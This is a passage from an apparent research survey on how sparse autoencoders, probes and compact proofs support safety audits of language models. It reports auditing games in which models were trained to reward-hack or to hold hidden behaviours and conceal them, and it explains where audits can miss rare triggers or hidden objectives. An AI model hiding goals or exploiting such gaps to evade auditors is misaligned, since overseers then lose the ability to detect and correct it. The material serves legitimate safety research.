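Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected in an online exchange that these comparisons don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well, because a classifier that uses few latents might generalise no better than a dense one even if the decomposition were perfect. This is a fair point about sparse classifiers, but it doesn't explain another of the DeepMind team's results. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations.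 That probe could use any number of latents, so the SAE seems to have left some information about harmful intent in the residual. For an auditor, this is direct evidence that a list of latents can be incomplete in a way that matters for safety.

The SAEs did help to clean the data by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences, which may have helped the dense probes, since they could otherwise have relied on them. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

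Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that when there are more concepts than dimensions, a linear probe can also be perfect in training and fail on a new combination of concepts. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71), as before, and the third feature always occurred alone in training. A probe that reports the first feature whenever the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 makes no training errors. If the first and third features then occur together, the first coordinate is 0.29 and the probe misses the first feature. A threshold of 0.2 would have detected it, but the training data give no reason to choose that threshold.

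### Audits of models with planted behaviours

A probe needs labelled examples, so auditors can't use one to look for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. SAEs don't have this limitation. To test whether SAEs help, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and others ran in 2025. The organisers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores should measure, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. It also doesn't show that SAEs were necessary, since Marks later listed semantic search, a way to find text by meaning, as a good alternative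 in the same game.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so that researchers can repeat the audit many times. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations. Half the models were trained on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it. All were then trained not to disclose it, with either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

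With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. On models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly worse than chat alone.

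SAEs did help in one case. A group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using an SAE, whose latents for regulation and AI governance suggested what to ask about. With tools that needed no access to the model's internals, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to pass specific tests. The SAE pointed to competitive programming, which was close, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

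At these rates, a clean audit also proves little. Suppose one model in ten hides a behaviour of this kind, and an audit finds it 58% of the time with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model hides one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only to about 8%.

The planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces in the activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools.

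Developers also now use learned features to study their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, describes SAE features and attribution graphs as experimental tools in its alignment assessment. A third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes similar work on Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network, then used gradients to find latents that seemed to cause a behaviour, with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Such latents can be evidence that a model represents something worrying during a particular action, but no recovery theorem makes their absence evidence that the model is safe.

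The results have changed some research plans. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the DeepMind team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now prefers methods it can test on tasks with a clear link to safety.

### Proofs about a model's performance

Another approach is to prove a guarantee about the model's outputs, using interpretability to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and 32 dimensions. A proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and an argument that the result can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

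The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the model's mechanism, which gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. One of them analyses attention scores and copying separately, and covers all inputs by considering worst cases with at most three distinct numbers.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy, on average |
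|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate attention from copying | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proven accuracy falls because the proof must use the worst case for anything the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle structureless noise, meaning small errors with no known pattern. A proof must treat these errors as if they all pushed in the most harmful direction.

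Error bounds can become much looser with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general method for proving such bounds, using a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that describes many layers with one shared code. If the error before a layer is at most e, the error after it is at most Ke plus any new error the layer adds, where K is an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a difference between inputs. With no initial error, K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after 20 layers is about 10,500, compared with 0.2 if K = 1.

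On a language model with 33 million parameters, the recipe gives useful bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model. Some of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. Penalising this during training made the crosscoder easier to analyse. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's benefit, compared with 10% without the penalty.

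*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and provable circuits still work only on small models.

A method that gives up certainty may still do better than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output from the structure of its weights. The method works for random weights, but trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary remain open problems. Both will probably require information about how the weights were produced, according to the paper.

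Even a compact proof for a large model would not complete a safety audit. A proven accuracy of 95.3% on the number task allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, which is more than enough to hide a secret trigger. The method also needs a formal definition of good performance, which nobody has for honesty.

### Theorems that do not exist yet

An auditor who searches a trained SAE for a concept needs a recovery theorem that matches how people train SAEs. It would assume a finite number of activations, ordinary gradient descent and the reconstruction error that the SAE reached. It would guarantee that, with 95% probability, every feature above a stated frequency and strength has a latent that fires on at least a stated share of the inputs containing that feature. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers only a simplified algorithm, and Nelson and colleagues' theorem requires unlimited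 data and a tiny error.

The reconstruction error of real SAEs may be the hardest problem for an audit. If an activation of length 1 is made up of 40 equally strong features at right angles to one another, each feature contributes 0.025 to the squared length. An SAE could miss six of them completely, reconstruct the rest exactly, and have a squared error of 0.15, which is still smaller than that of the standard SAE on Pythia-160M.

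There is also no theorem that usefully limits how much the residual can affect the output. Such a theorem would give a number B such that, for every input in a stated class, removing the residual changes the output by at most B. B would depend on the size of the residual and on how strongly later layers react to it. For example, if the output is linear with a gradient of length 5, a residual of length 0.4 can shift it by up to 2. If the output is the difference between two logits, a shift of 2 can raise the probability of one option over the other from 50% to 88%.

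Ladner and Althoff bound only the size of the residual, in one layer and near one sentence. Their bound of 1 per coordinate allows the residual a length of up to about 28 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Average reconstruction error is even less informative about rare features, which could include a secret trigger. If a feature appears in one activation in a million, with a squared length of 1, an SAE that ignores it adds at most 0.000001 to the average error.

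Most attribution theorems are about explaining a single number, but an auditor wants to know about a behaviour, such as refusing, that a model can express in countless ways. Deleting a phrase from the prompt might make one particular refusal much less likely while the model still refuses 99% of the time with different wording. A suitable theorem would bound how much the probability of the behaviour changes under every one of a large set of replacements for the phrase, using far fewer model runs than there are replacements.

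Sampling can already estimate how much one token replacement changes the refusal rate. As with random orders for a Shapley value, about 2,950 pairs of answers, one from each version of the prompt, give an estimate within 0.05 of the true change with 95% confidence. This assumes that someone can reliably tell which answers are refusals. Testing 50,000 possible tokens at one position would take about 300 million answers, and more if the 95% confidence must hold for all the estimates together.

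For deployment, an auditor needs a theorem whose condition can be checked on the data at hand and whose conclusion applies to data that differ in a stated way. Even the restricted isometry property covers only new combinations of known atoms. For entirely new atoms, the auditor can at most hope for a reliable warning, and reconstruction error doesn't always provide one. Suppose an SAE has learned (1, 0) for "French" and (0, 1) for "legal", and an unrelated feature with the atom (0.71, 0.71) appears in deployment. The SAE can reconstruct the new feature perfectly by activating "French" and "legal" together, and the auditor will mistake the input for a French legal text.
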